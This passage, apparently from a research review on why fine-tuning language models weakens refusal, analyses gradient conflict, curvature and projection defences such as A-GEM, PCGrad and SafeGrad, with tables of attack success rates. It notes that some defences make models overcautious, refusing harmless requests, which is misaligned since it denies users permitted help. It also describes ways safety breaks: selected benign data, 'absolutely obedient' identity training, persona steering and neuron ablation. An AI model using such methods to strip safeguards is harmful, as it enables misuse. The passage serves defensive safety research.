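| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
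| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Explicitly harmful | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When all weights were trained, the overlap score separated the harmful data and the two sets of bad advice from the three benign sets at the top of the table. It failed on the selected Alpaca examples, which are ordinary instructions that earlier researchers had picked by gradient matching because they damage safety. Training on them raised LLaMA's harmfulness to 3.70, slightly above the figure for bad medical advice, yet their overlap score did not stand out from those of the benign sets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the random projection was too noisy or that Alpaca is too varied. Whatever the reason, the score failed in the case most relevant to persona training, where harmless-looking text weakens refusal. GSM8K is also hard to reconcile with the score, since it made Qwen nearly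 as harmful as the selected examples did, although Springer and colleagues report substantially lower overlap for benign data.

Under LoRA, the overlap score did not clearly track harmfulness on either model. Springer and colleagues think that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before training less reliable. This limits the score's practical value, because so much persona training uses LoRA. The LoRA results also count against their claim that every fine-tuning run increased harmfulness. LLaMA's harmfulness score was 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after fine-tuning on SamSum and GSM8K.

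The experiments leave the most distinctive part of the theory untested. The overlap score is computed from the finished change in weights, so a developer must train the model first. It also doesn't show whether the model moved straight into the sensitive subspace or curved into it. Springer and colleagues did not measure curvature coupling, because they describe doing so as computationally prohibitive, and did not track the safety loss over time to look for fourth-power growth.

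Curvature coupling may be easier to estimate than they suggest. The full Hessian is far too large to store, but the product Hg can be approximated by taking the gradient on the same batch at the current weights and after a small move along g, then dividing the difference by the size of the move. The average squared dot product of Hg with the gradients of individual safe answers then approximates γ². Rounding errors would need care, but the calculation is feasible for the role-play data of Zhao and colleagues, and comparing villains with gentler characters would show whether coupling varies with the persona.

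*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* comes closest to separating the two effects. It trained Pythia-70M, a very small language model, on narrow data and then on pretraining text, and split each step's change in the loss on the narrow data into first- and second-order parts. The second-order part mattered more when narrow data made up a larger share of the fine-tuning mixture. That part reflects the curvature of the loss on the data being forgotten, whereas Springer and colleagues' drift comes from the curvature of the task loss. The experiment therefore supports the idea that curvature matters, but not their specific mechanism.

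### Whether the theorem rules out projection

Several defences constrain fine-tuning by removing the part of each update that would affect safety. Springer and colleagues' theorem describes unconstrained gradient flow, so it does not establish their claims that current defences are fundamentally insufficient and that first-order methods cannot detect or defend against the danger.

Suppose training in the two-weight example takes steps of size 0.1, and before each step a defence removes whatever part of the task gradient opposes the current safety gradient. The first step moves the weights to (0.1, 0). The safety gradient is still zero there, so the defence removes nothing, and the second step moves them to (0.19, −0.005). The safety gradient is now (0, −0.5), which opposes the task gradient, so the defence blocks any further fall in b. The safety loss stays at 0.00125 for the rest of training,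 compared with 22.2 without the defence, but the task loss falls more slowly, by 0.50 in total instead of 0.67.

A fixed projection also works in this example. The Fisher matrix at the start already identifies b as the sensitive weight, and blocking every change to b keeps the safety loss at zero. The main theorem likewise defines the sensitive subspace at the starting weights, so the weights cannot drift into it if a method removes it from every update. The theorem does show that checking the angle once and then training without a constraint is not enough to preserve safety.

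Springer and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since they say that the drift is inevitable "unless projections are continuously updated". A later abstract is more cautious still. Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), with Springer among them, claim only sufficient conditions under which static first-order protection "can fail". (The site papers.cool lists this abstract under an apparently unrelated title, *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*.)

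### How a projection could still fail

A fixed projection fails if the sensitive directions rotate. Suppose the safety loss in the example were 50(b − 0.25a²)². At the start, b is still the only sensitive weight, so a fixed projection holds it at zero while a rises to 1. But the safe weights lie on the curve b = 0.25a², so the model ends up with a safety loss of 3.1, and the sensitive direction has turned by about 27 degrees. A defence that recomputed the safety gradient at every step of 0.1 would stay close to the curve and keep the loss below 0.02.

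Springer and colleagues' appendix accounts for rotation with a correction that weakens their lower bound, but it does not prove that projections fail. The possible rotation grows with the distance the weights have moved. It is smaller when the Fisher matrix changes slowly and when a wide gap separates the sensitive eigenvalues from the rest. A fixed projection should therefore be most reliable in short runs with small updates.

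In a real network, changes in earlier layers can make a projection out of date. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a projection once and applies it throughout training. If a layer receives activations h on harmful prompts, the projection keeps ΔW·h close to zero, where ΔW is the change in the layer's weights, so the layer's output barely changes. But if earlier layers change, the input becomes h + Δh, and ΔW·Δh need not be close to zero. The paper's analysis drops this term as second-order, although a projected update can affect refusal through it. The paper also adds a penalty that keeps safety-related activations near their original values, which should limit Δh.

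LoRA is an even clearer case. While its matrix B is still zero, changes to A have no effect on the outputs, so a Fisher matrix computed then marks every direction in A as harmless. Once B has moved, changes to A do affect the outputs and some may affect refusal, but a projection computed at the start does not protect against them.

The evidence on how much the sensitive directions change is mixed. Guo and colleagues found that after 100 benign examples, the largest safety eigenvalue in the last layer's output projection grew 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. In the middle layers it fell. The Fisher matrix therefore changes considerably within a short run, but eigenvalues show changes in sensitivity, not whether the sensitive directions rotate.

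Lost refusals could also have caused the increase. Guo and colleagues built their matrix from the gradients of fixed refusal answers, and those gradients grow when refusal becomes less likely. In the one-parameter model, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², which rises sixteenfold as the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.6. This effect cannot explain the decline in the middle layers. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, however, reports that fine-tuned models preserve the geometric structure of their loss on harmful content. Comparing the leading eigenvectors before and after training would test for rotation more directly.

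Recomputing the sensitive directions reduces the problem, but the estimates may still be poor. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) estimate a Fisher matrix from 500 prompts and keep the directions that account for 90% of its total. They acknowledge that their estimate is biased because it uses fixed answers instead of answers drawn from the model. The estimate also covers only the kinds of request in the sample.

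How often the protected directions are recomputed also matters. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, protecting general abilities during safety training. It recomputes the directions every K steps, and its guarantee holds only up to errors from the delay between updates and from gradient noise. SafeAnchor recomputes them much less often, after each of three training stages (medicine, law and code), and each stage makes three passes over 5,000 examples.

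Even so, SafeAnchor preserved most of the safety of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The model's combined score for refusal, truthfulness and lack of bias was 91.4 before training, 43.6 after ordinary LoRA training and 85.2 with SafeAnchor. The method also includes a KL penalty and a short repair stage that runs if refusal falls by more than 5%, so the projection accounts for only part of the benefit. The repair stage ran in three of 15 cases, so some harmful drift occurred despite the projection and the penalty.

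*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) provides evidence that even a fixed direction can be useful. It measured the cosine between a model's activation drift during fine-tuning on harmless data and a direction derived from the model's earlier training. The cosine was 0.429 after the first update and 0.647 by step 20. Blocking movement along that direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss on the task. The rising cosine is consistent with a path that bends, but the large value after a single update suggests that much of the drift began immediately. The measurements are of activations, so they do not show whether the first weight update was orthogonal to the sensitive subspace.

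## Tests of whether gradient conflict causes the loss of refusal

To show that gradient conflict causes a loss of refusal, a researcher has to change the amount of conflict and see whether refusal changes with it. Most attempts do this by choosing which examples to train on, and nearly all of them use general instruction data instead of persona data.

### Some harmless examples do more damage than others

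He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked harmless examples by how much their gradients resembled those of harmful answers and differed from those of refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Before this training, the model complied with none of AdvBench's 520 harmful requests. After it, the attack success rate was 66.5% with the highest-ranked examples, 13.0% with random ones and 3.8% with the lowest-ranked.

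On Dolly, the highest-ranked examples again did the most damage, with a corresponding rate of 53.3%, but the lowest-ranked examples did more damage than random ones (17.5% against 8.2%), with wide variation between runs.

Many of the highest-ranked examples were lists or arithmetic. When He and colleagues took 100 random examples and rewrote the answers as lists, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Examples ranked with one model's gradients also made other models less safe. Llama-3-8B's ASR was 43.3% with the selected examples and 25.9% with random ones. The ranking therefore seems to reflect features of the text, such as its format, as well as peculiarities of one model's weights.

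The cosines were close to zero and did not closely track the ASR. Gradients of random examples had an average cosine of about −0.04 with gradients of harmful answers, so a small training step on random examples should have made harmful answers slightly less likely. Yet training on random examples raised the ASR. Lists had a cosine of 0.05 and school mathematics problems 0.01, but training on random samples of each gave similar ASRs, 39.4% and 41.0%.

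Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found equally damaging examples without using any safety data. They scored each example by the size of its own gradient, with a correction for answer length. GPT-4 rated the resulting models' answers to 330 harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful:

| 100 examples used to train Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | Dolly |
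|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| Chosen by the method of He and colleagues | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Chosen by gradient size and length | 3.47 | 3.71 |

Later papers often cite this result as evidence of gradient conflict, but the score includes no safety gradient that the task gradient could conflict with. He et al. rescale the gradients to equal length, so they rank examples only by direction, whereas Guan et al. use length and ignore direction. Both methods find damaging examples, so the damage alone doesn't show that direction was responsible.

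*DataShield* (2026) finds such examples without gradients. It scores each example by its activations, and the 1,000 highest-scoring examples produced the highest ASR in most of the paper's comparisons on three models.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested removing suspect examples instead of training on them alone. They removed the 20% of Tulu 3's 939,343 training examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses. This cut the success rate of GCG attacks by up to 22% across Qwen, Llama and Olmo models and largely preserved the models' abilities. It worked better than filtering with a language-model judge, which suggests that the gradients carry information about safety that is hard to see in the text. The result is evidence that gradient direction matters in realistic training, although the filter measures similarity to unsafe answers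 rather than opposition to refusals.

### Low-conflict examples also broke refusal

If conflict were necessary for the loss of refusal, training on low-conflict examples would leave refusal intact. Guo and colleagues tested this prediction on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and on two copies given extra safety training, one with 256 examples and the other with about 10,000. They trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples for five passes (25 updates). They then used GPT-4o mini to judge the models' answers to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI.

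The low-conflict examples were those ranked lowest by two methods. One ranks examples by how similar their gradients are to those of harmful data, and the other uses the size-based score of Guan and colleagues. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Starting model | Before training | Random examples | Least similar to harmful data | Lowest size-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
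| Original | 6.20 | 76.20 | 52.70 | 66.67 |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0.00 | 83.00 | 54.20 | 61.82 |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 0.00 | 63.40 | 54.55 | 70.61 |

The supposedly low-conflict examples gave attack success rates between 52.7% and 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83.0% for random examples. Their rate was lower in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, on the model with the most safety training, it was higher (70.6% against 63.4%).

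That reversal may be partly noise. Elsewhere in the paper, Guo and colleagues report ASRs of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% for runs of the same three models on 100 Alpaca examples. These differ from the random-example results by up to four points, and the reversal is only seven points. Each figure is an average over only two random seeds.

Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how severe the collapse is but is not necessary for it. They also state that high-conflict examples broke refusal to a comparable degree, but they give figures only for low-conflict and random examples. Their figures therefore show how much damage remains when conflict is supposedly low, but not how much more damage high conflict adds.

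### Whether the low-conflict examples were really low in conflict

Guo and colleagues attribute their similarity ranking to He and colleagues, but it omits the comparison with refusals that He and colleagues found important. When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples only by similarity to harmful answers, fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked examples gave an attack success rate of 53.1%, slightly more than the 46.6% from the highest-ranked. Adding the comparison with refusals reduced the rate for the lowest-ranked examples to 3.8%.

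Guo and colleagues' lowest-ranked examples produced ASRs of 52.7% to 54.6%, close to the 53.1% that He and colleagues obtained with the incomplete ranking. The match is partly a coincidence because the models and test sets differ, but both studies show that low similarity to harmful answers does not make an example safe. This may be because a model can reply in many ways, so training can make one particular harmful answer less likely without making a refusal more likely.

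The size-based score ignores the gradient's direction, so a small gradient can still point directly against the safety gradient and a large one can point towards it. Neither ranking therefore isolates examples whose gradients agree with those of refusals.

The experiment shows that refusal can collapse after training on examples that common gradient-based scores rate as low-risk. But both rankings use the starting weights, and conflict between the task and safety gradients can develop later in training, as in the theory of Springer and colleagues. The experiment therefore does not show that refusal collapses when these gradients never conflict.

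Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that harmless training that opposed a model's refusals damaged safety only when further conditions held, which is evidence that such opposition is not always enough to damage safety.

### The alternative: recognition without refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that fine-tuned models still detect harmful requests but that their last layers no longer turn this detection into a refusal. They call the link between detection and refusal "routing". They start from the rise in curvature in the final layers after training on 100 harmless examples. Safety training had reduced the largest eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.

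Curvature does not show what the model computes, so Guo and colleagues also applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which tokens score highest at each layer. In the fine-tuned model, the score of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but the score of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended higher.

The refusal margin is the highest score of any refusal token minus the highest score of any compliant one. Activation patching copies an activation from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Patching the final-layer activation from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the safe model's refusal margin. Patching in the opposite direction made the safe model favour compliance.

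The 96.9% figure is weak evidence for the routing account. A model calculates its next-token scores directly from the final layer's activation, through one normalisation and one matrix. Copying that activation from the safe model must therefore reproduce nearly all of the safe model's scores, wherever in the network the damage arose. The weaker effect of patching earlier layers is better evidence, because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers partly overrode an intact refusal signal. This result is also ambiguous, because the patch replaced the activation at only one position and later layers still drew on the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the prompt.

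Guo and colleagues also showed that refusal is easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" also reduced the ASR without changing the weights, from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with about 10,000.

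Such quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning did not erase everything the model had learned about harmful requests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* likewise concludes that fine-tuning shifts safety behaviour without erasing it. But a model can continue an apology with a refusal without recognising the harm, because the two usually go together in text. Ten refusals might also teach a model to refuse more requests of all kinds. Guo and colleagues measured general ability after recovery but not refusals of harmless requests, so the restored models may have refused more of those too.

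Other work supports the distinction between recognising harm and refusing. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, found that amplifying the activation direction that best detects harmful requests does not control refusal. Harmful training data may do more damage by changing the refusal directions themselves. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten harmful examples and found that the directions involved in refusal moved, which it distinguishes from the model using them less.

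Gradient conflict could cause the routing failure that Guo and colleagues present as an alternative to it. Routing concerns which part of the model stops working, not how training changed that part, which is what gradient conflict would explain. If the task gradient opposed the safety gradient in the last layers, it would produce the same late-layer damage, surviving refusal signal and quick recovery.

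### How much the training settings matter

Guo and colleagues compared low-conflict and random examples under harsh training. Updating all of Llama's weights on 100 random examples also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples, the score was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Such large changes could damage refusal along with many other skills, whether or not the gradients conflict.

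With LoRA, the same model had an ASR of only 2.4% after 100 examples, and its MMLU score barely changed. But limiting the rank does not guarantee safety. After 5,000 examples with LoRA, the ASR was 44.8%, although the MMLU score had fallen by only about three points. Full training of Qwen2.5-7B on 100 examples raised its ASR from 7.3% to 63.6% and lowered its MMLU score by less than five points. General damage probably contributed to Llama's collapse, but a model can also stop refusing while keeping most of its general knowledge.

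Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor optimisation settings often cause the loss of safety that other researchers attribute to an inherent trade-off. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches averaged before each update. Good settings reduced the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised the model's instruction-following score from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. They allowed more passes through the data when learning was slow, so the model was not safer just because it had learned less.

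Both cases used the same data and starting model, so the initial conflict between the objectives should also have been the same. Initial conflict therefore cannot determine the outcome by itself. But conflict could still be a cause, because smaller steps reduce the harm from each conflicting update, and larger batches average out the conflict from unusual examples.

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on the training data as well as the settings. Kim and colleagues found an ASR of 18.46% after training on about 50,000 Alpaca examples but only 0.19% after 50,000 from ORCA, another instruction dataset. The model trained on ORCA also followed instructions slightly better.

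Kim and colleagues also added random noise to a model's weights. At a certain level of noise, refusal disappeared while general ability declined only slowly. Random noise has no training objective, so it can remove refusal without any conflict between objectives. However, the noise has to be large, because a small random change barely moves the weights along the sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues describe. The experiment shows that refusal is more fragile than general ability, but it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning acts like random drift.

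### Removing the conflict directly

Kim and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct causal test in this literature when they used A-GEM as a baseline. A-GEM is a method from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. It compares each task gradient with the average gradient on stored safety examples. When the two conflict, it removes the opposing part of the task gradient before the update. The table gives instruction-following scores out of 10, followed by ASRs in per cent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

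| Method | Dolly score | Dolly ASR | Alpaca score | Alpaca ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.46 | 15.96 | 4.98 | 18.46 |
| General penalty on the weights | 3.81 | 14.42 | 4.13 | 18.46 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 4.30 | 4.81 | 4.97 | 9.81 |
| A-GEM | 3.81 | 0.58 | 4.16 | 2.31 |
| Weight averaging | 4.33 | 2.70 | 5.38 | 3.08 |

A-GEM nearly eliminated successful attacks by removing the gradient conflict, whereas the general penalty left the attack success rate nearly unchanged. The two had almost the same instruction-following scores, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the part of the update that opposes safety causes much of the loss of refusal.

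But weight averaging, which uses no safety gradient, also worked well. It keeps a running average of the model's weights during training, which limits sudden departures from the original weights. So removing gradient conflict is not the only effective way to preserve refusal.

The experiment also lacks a control that removes an equally large part of the gradient in a direction unrelated to safety, so some of A-GEM's benefit could come from smaller updates. A-GEM may also have made the model overcautious. The model scored 67.6 on harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 80.5 after ordinary fine-tuning.

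In one experiment that resembles persona training, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ten of the "identity shifting" examples, which teach it to be an absolutely obedient agent. The attack success rate was 45.77% with ordinary settings and 0% with tuned settings. This could mean that a model can learn a new identity without losing refusal. But a model that learned nothing from the ten examples would also have kept refusing, and the test of general instruction-following does not show whether the safer model had adopted the obedient identity.

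### Persona directions and refusal directions

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) examines the relationship between persona and refusal in model activations, without fine-tuning. Zhong and Li calculated a direction for a "compliant" persona by comparing activations under contrasting instructions, and a refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. The cosine between the two directions was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B. This opposition was mild but real, since cosines with a random direction stayed within 0.045 of zero.

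The effect on behaviour was much larger. When Zhong and Li pushed Llama's activations along the compliant direction, its refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen it fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Evidently, one direction can have a substantial influence on another even when the cosine between them is small.

Llama often stopped refusing without giving a harmful answer. Zhong and Li classified 42.2% of its answers as successful bypasses of refusal and 56.2% as degenerate, meaning that they were neither refusals nor harmful and were often incoherent or off-topic. A judge that counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success would have more than doubled the apparent rate of harmful answers.

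Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction. This did not help in an early layer, but in late layers it brought the refusal rate back to between 42.8% and 65.5% in Llama. They conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. This resembles the routing account of Guo and colleagues, in which the late layers also do not use a signal that is still present.

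The most striking result was that removing the persona direction at the layer where it had been added restored refusal to 96.8%, but this is simply because the removal largely cancels the addition. Removing the direction two layers later is a better test, since the intervening layers have already processed the change. That restored refusal to 85.9%, whereas removing a random direction had no effect.

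Zhong and Li define the compliant persona by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold or refuse, so the persona is connected with refusal by definition. This limits what the study shows about characters such as a pirate, a medieval queen or a cheerful friend, which might have a very different effect.

### Why an angle between activations is not an angle between gradients

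The cosine of −0.18 compares prompt activations, so it does not measure gradient conflict. A weight gradient also depends on the answer that training is meant to make more likely.

Suppose a weight matrix receives an activation a, and let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. For a single token, the gradient for the matrix is δaᵀ, the table of every entry of δ multiplied by every entry of a. The dot product of the gradients from two examples is then

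g₁ · g₂ = (δ₁ · δ₂)(a₁ · a₂).

Reddy and colleagues use this structure to store gradients compactly. It also explains why similar activations do not imply compatible gradients. For example, let a₁ = (1, 0) for a persona prompt and a₂ = (0.6, 0.8) for a harmful request, so their dot product is 0.6. If δ₁ and δ₂ are both (1, 0), the gradients also have a dot product of 0.6 and the objectives agree. If δ₂ is instead (−1, 0), the gradients' dot product is −0.6 and the objectives conflict, although the activations are unchanged. A full gradient sums such terms over many tokens and layers, which further weakens the link between similar activations and compatible gradients.

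A persona direction is even less like a gradient, because it is a difference between average activations and involves neither a target answer nor a loss. The same objection applies to the overlap between warmth and compliance that Cheung and Yang measured.

A researcher could connect the two kinds of evidence indirectly by calculating the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations and taking its dot product with the persona direction. A positive value would mean that a small push along the direction makes refusal less likely. The researcher would also have to measure whether fine-tuning on the persona moves the activations that way. Zhong and Li applied a large push manually, so their experiment shows how refusal would change if training moved the model along that direction, but not whether training does so.

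### Why results on neutral data don't settle the persona case

Even conclusive evidence that neutral data can destroy refusal without gradient conflict would not establish how persona data affect refusal, because a loss of refusal can have several causes. For example, general drift could lower refusal somewhat for every character, while gradient conflict lowers it further for some.

Zhao and colleagues' models of Freddy Krueger and Queen Catherine differ by 70 points in refusal, which makes this combination plausible. However, the gap could also arise because some characters' data move the weights much further than others'. Comparing the size of the weight changes for each character would help separate these explanations.

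Guo and colleagues' harsh settings would also make a persona effect hard to detect, because random examples already raise the ASR to 83%, leaving little room for a villain persona to raise it more than a neutral assistant does. Their LoRA runs on 100 examples would be a better starting point, because neutral data there left the original Llama's refusals almost intact.

There is no reason to expect the persona and safety gradients to conflict for every persona. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* uses a safety-minded role as the training target, and the data for such a persona can push towards refusal. Gao and colleagues found conflict in many steps of training on a sentiment task, which has no persona, so finding conflict in a role-play run would not show that the persona had caused it.

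In a direct experiment, a researcher could choose LoRA settings under which training on plain answers leaves refusal intact, then train one model on answers in Krueger's voice and another on answers in Catherine's. If only the Krueger model lost its refusals, the researcher would repeat that run twice, once removing the conflicting part of each gradient and once removing a random part of the same size. If refusal survived only in the first repeat, and that model still sounded like Krueger, this would be strong evidence that gradient conflict had caused the loss.

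## Gradient surgery

A-GEM is a form of gradient surgery that removes the part of each task gradient opposing safety. Kim and colleagues used it to nearly eliminate successful attacks. Other forms of gradient surgery differ in which gradient they change and what they add afterwards, and these choices determine how much protection they can guarantee.

### PCGrad

The term comes from Yu and colleagues, whose multi-task method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), changes nothing when two gradients agree or are at right angles. When the task gradient t and the safety gradient s conflict, it replaces t with

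t′ = t − (t · s / ‖s‖²) s.

The projection subtracts the part of t that lies along s, leaving t′ at right angles to s. In the earlier example, t = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1), so t · s = −2 and ‖s‖² = 2. The projected gradient t′ is (3, 1) + (−1, 1) = (2, 2), and its dot product with s is zero. A descent step along t′ therefore leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. With a step size of 0.1, the persona loss falls by 0.8, compared with 1.0 without surgery.

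PCGrad treats the objectives equally, so it also projects s against the original t, which gives (−0.4, 1.2). The update is the sum of the two projected gradients, (1.6, 3.2). A step of 0.1 lowers the persona loss by 0.8 and the safety loss by 0.16. With more than two tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order.

Yu and colleagues prove two theorems about the sum of the losses for a pair of tasks. The first assumes that both losses are convex and that the gradient of their sum changes at a rate of at most L. With a step size of at most 1/L, PCGrad converges either to the minimum of the sum or to a point where the two tasks' gradients are exactly opposite. At such a point, each projection removes the whole gradient, so training stops even if the sum could still fall. Yu and colleagues expect noise in real batches to make exact opposition unlikely.

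The second theorem drops convexity and compares a single PCGrad step with an ordinary step on the sum. PCGrad does at least as well if the conflict is strong enough, the curvature is high enough and the step is large enough. The first of these conditions is

cos(t, s) ≤ −2‖t‖ ‖s‖ / (‖t‖² + ‖s‖²).

This condition is easiest to meet when one gradient is much longer than the other. In the example, the cosine is −0.45, above the threshold of −0.75, so the theorem does not apply. The required step size is also at least 2/L, twice the maximum in the first theorem, so no step size satisfies both.

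Neither theorem guarantees that the safety loss itself will fall, and language model losses are not convex. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes its convergence hard to analyse in general. It also notes that PCGrad depends on the random order of its projections, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right.

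### SafeGrad

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. A customer's data may include harmful examples, and the company has a small trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers. Safety has priority, so SafeGrad projects only the task gradient and leaves the safety gradient unchanged.

At each step, SafeGrad computes t on a batch of customer data and s on a batch of safety data. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model's outputs. If t · s is negative, SafeGrad replaces t with t′. It then adds s with weight ρ, so the update after a conflict is t′ + ρs. In the example with ρ = 1, this is (2, 2) + (−1, 1) = (1, 3), and a step of 0.1 lowers the persona loss by 0.6 and the safety loss by 0.2.

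A weighted sum with ρ = 2 gives exactly the same update, and this is no coincidence. Substituting the formula for t′ turns SafeGrad's update into

t + (ρ + c) s, where c = −(t · s) / ‖s‖² if the gradients conflict and c = 0 if they do not.

SafeGrad is therefore a weighted sum that puts more weight on safety whenever the gradients conflict, and the increase is larger when the conflict is stronger. This could explain why SafeGrad performs better than fixed mixtures when harmful data become more common.

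In the main test, Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with LoRA to classify the sentiment of sentences. Each run used 1,000 training examples, 5% to 25% of them harmful, and 100 safety examples. They then used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, to check the trained model's answers to 1,000 harmful requests. The harmful score is the percentage of answers flagged as unsafe.

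| Harmful share of training data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | 34.90 | 51.00 | 53.00 | 54.10 | 53.80 | 49.36 |
| Harmful score, SafeGrad | 3.30 | 3.90 | 4.30 | 4.40 | 4.20 | 4.02 |
| Task accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | 94.38 | 94.15 | 94.50 | 94.38 | 94.04 | 94.29 |
| Task accuracy, SafeGrad | 93.69 | 93.58 | 93.92 | 93.46 | 93.92 | 93.71 |

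SafeGrad cut the average harmful score from 49.36% to 4.02% and lowered accuracy by about half a point. The average harmful score also fell on other tasks, from 42.00% to 3.86% for sorting news by topic and from 33.22% to 3.80% for school mathematics. With other models on the sentiment task, it fell from 53.06% to 2.92% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.52% to 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy in mathematics was higher with SafeGrad (66.2% against 60.0%), perhaps because the KL loss kept the model closer to its original state.

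SafeGrad's advantage over simpler methods depends on how much of the data is harmful. With 5% harmful data, SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into the training data, had a harmful score of 3.1%, slightly lower than SafeGrad's. With 25% harmful data, SafeInstr's score rose to 37.5%. Persona data are usually harmless, so the results with little harmful data are more relevant, but Yi and colleagues did not report harmful scores for entirely benign data.

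### How much of the benefit comes from projection

SafeGrad combines a projection, a KL loss and a dedicated safety batch at every step. With 20% harmful data, mixing in safety examples gave a harmful score of 32.7%, SafeGrad with a cross-entropy loss on refusals gave 11.7%, and SafeGrad with the KL loss gave 4.4%. The gap between the two losses was wider in a separate test with only ten safety examples, where SafeGrad's harmful score was 31.5% with cross-entropy and 4.6% with KL divergence. Using more than 20 safety examples brought no clear gain for the KL version.

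The drop from 32.7% to 11.7% does not show the effect of the projection alone. When 100 safety examples are mixed with 1,000 others, they make up a small share of each batch, whereas SafeGrad computes a full safety gradient at every step. The comparison lacks a control run with the same KL loss and safety batches but no projection.

Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, and the harmful score stayed between 3.4% and 4.4% while accuracy fell from 93.92% to 92.78%. At ρ = 100, the fixed weight is probably much larger than the extra weight c that the projection adds, unless the safety gradient is much shorter than the task gradient. That run would then be close to an ordinary weighted sum with a KL loss, and it was about as safe as the runs with lower ρ. This is some indirect evidence that projection may be mainly a way to reach a suitable weight without searching for it.

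Yi and colleagues also did not test whether SafeGrad makes a model refuse more harmless requests. This is a risk because A-GEM appeared to make Llama-2 overcautious. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Training on refusals of harmful requests produces gradients that align more closely with refusing a harmless but risky-sounding request than with answering it. A strong safety gradient can therefore push a model towards refusing both kinds of request.

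Gradient surgery also adds computational overhead. SafeGrad's use of resources, measured as memory multiplied by time, was about twice that of ordinary fine-tuning when it used cross-entropy and nearly four times when it used KL divergence, which needs a second copy of the model. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation*, put the usual overhead at two to three times. They avoid it by using a small model to select training examples whose gradients are nearly at right angles to those of general skills, then training a larger model on those examples in the ordinary way. Their method protects general abilities, and it relies on the angles being similar in both models.

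### Choosing which gradient to change

Gao and colleagues use NeuronGuard to train a model to refuse even when its main safety-related neurons are off. Every 200 steps, a simple classifier at each layer picks the 5% of neurons to switch off. When the task and safety gradients conflict, NeuronGuard picks one of them at random, projects it against the other and adds the two together.

Half of the conflicting steps therefore have no guarantee about safety. In the example, projecting s and keeping t gives the update (3, 1) + (−0.4, 1.2) = (2.6, 2.2). A step of 0.1 with this update raises the safety loss by 0.04, whereas projecting t would have lowered it by 0.2.

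Gao and colleagues nevertheless found that the random choice worked best. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same kind of sentiment task and measured its attack success rate (ASR) under NeuroStrike, an attack that switches off safety-related neurons.

| Treatment of conflicting gradients | Task accuracy | ASR under NeuroStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Add them unchanged | 59% | 80% |
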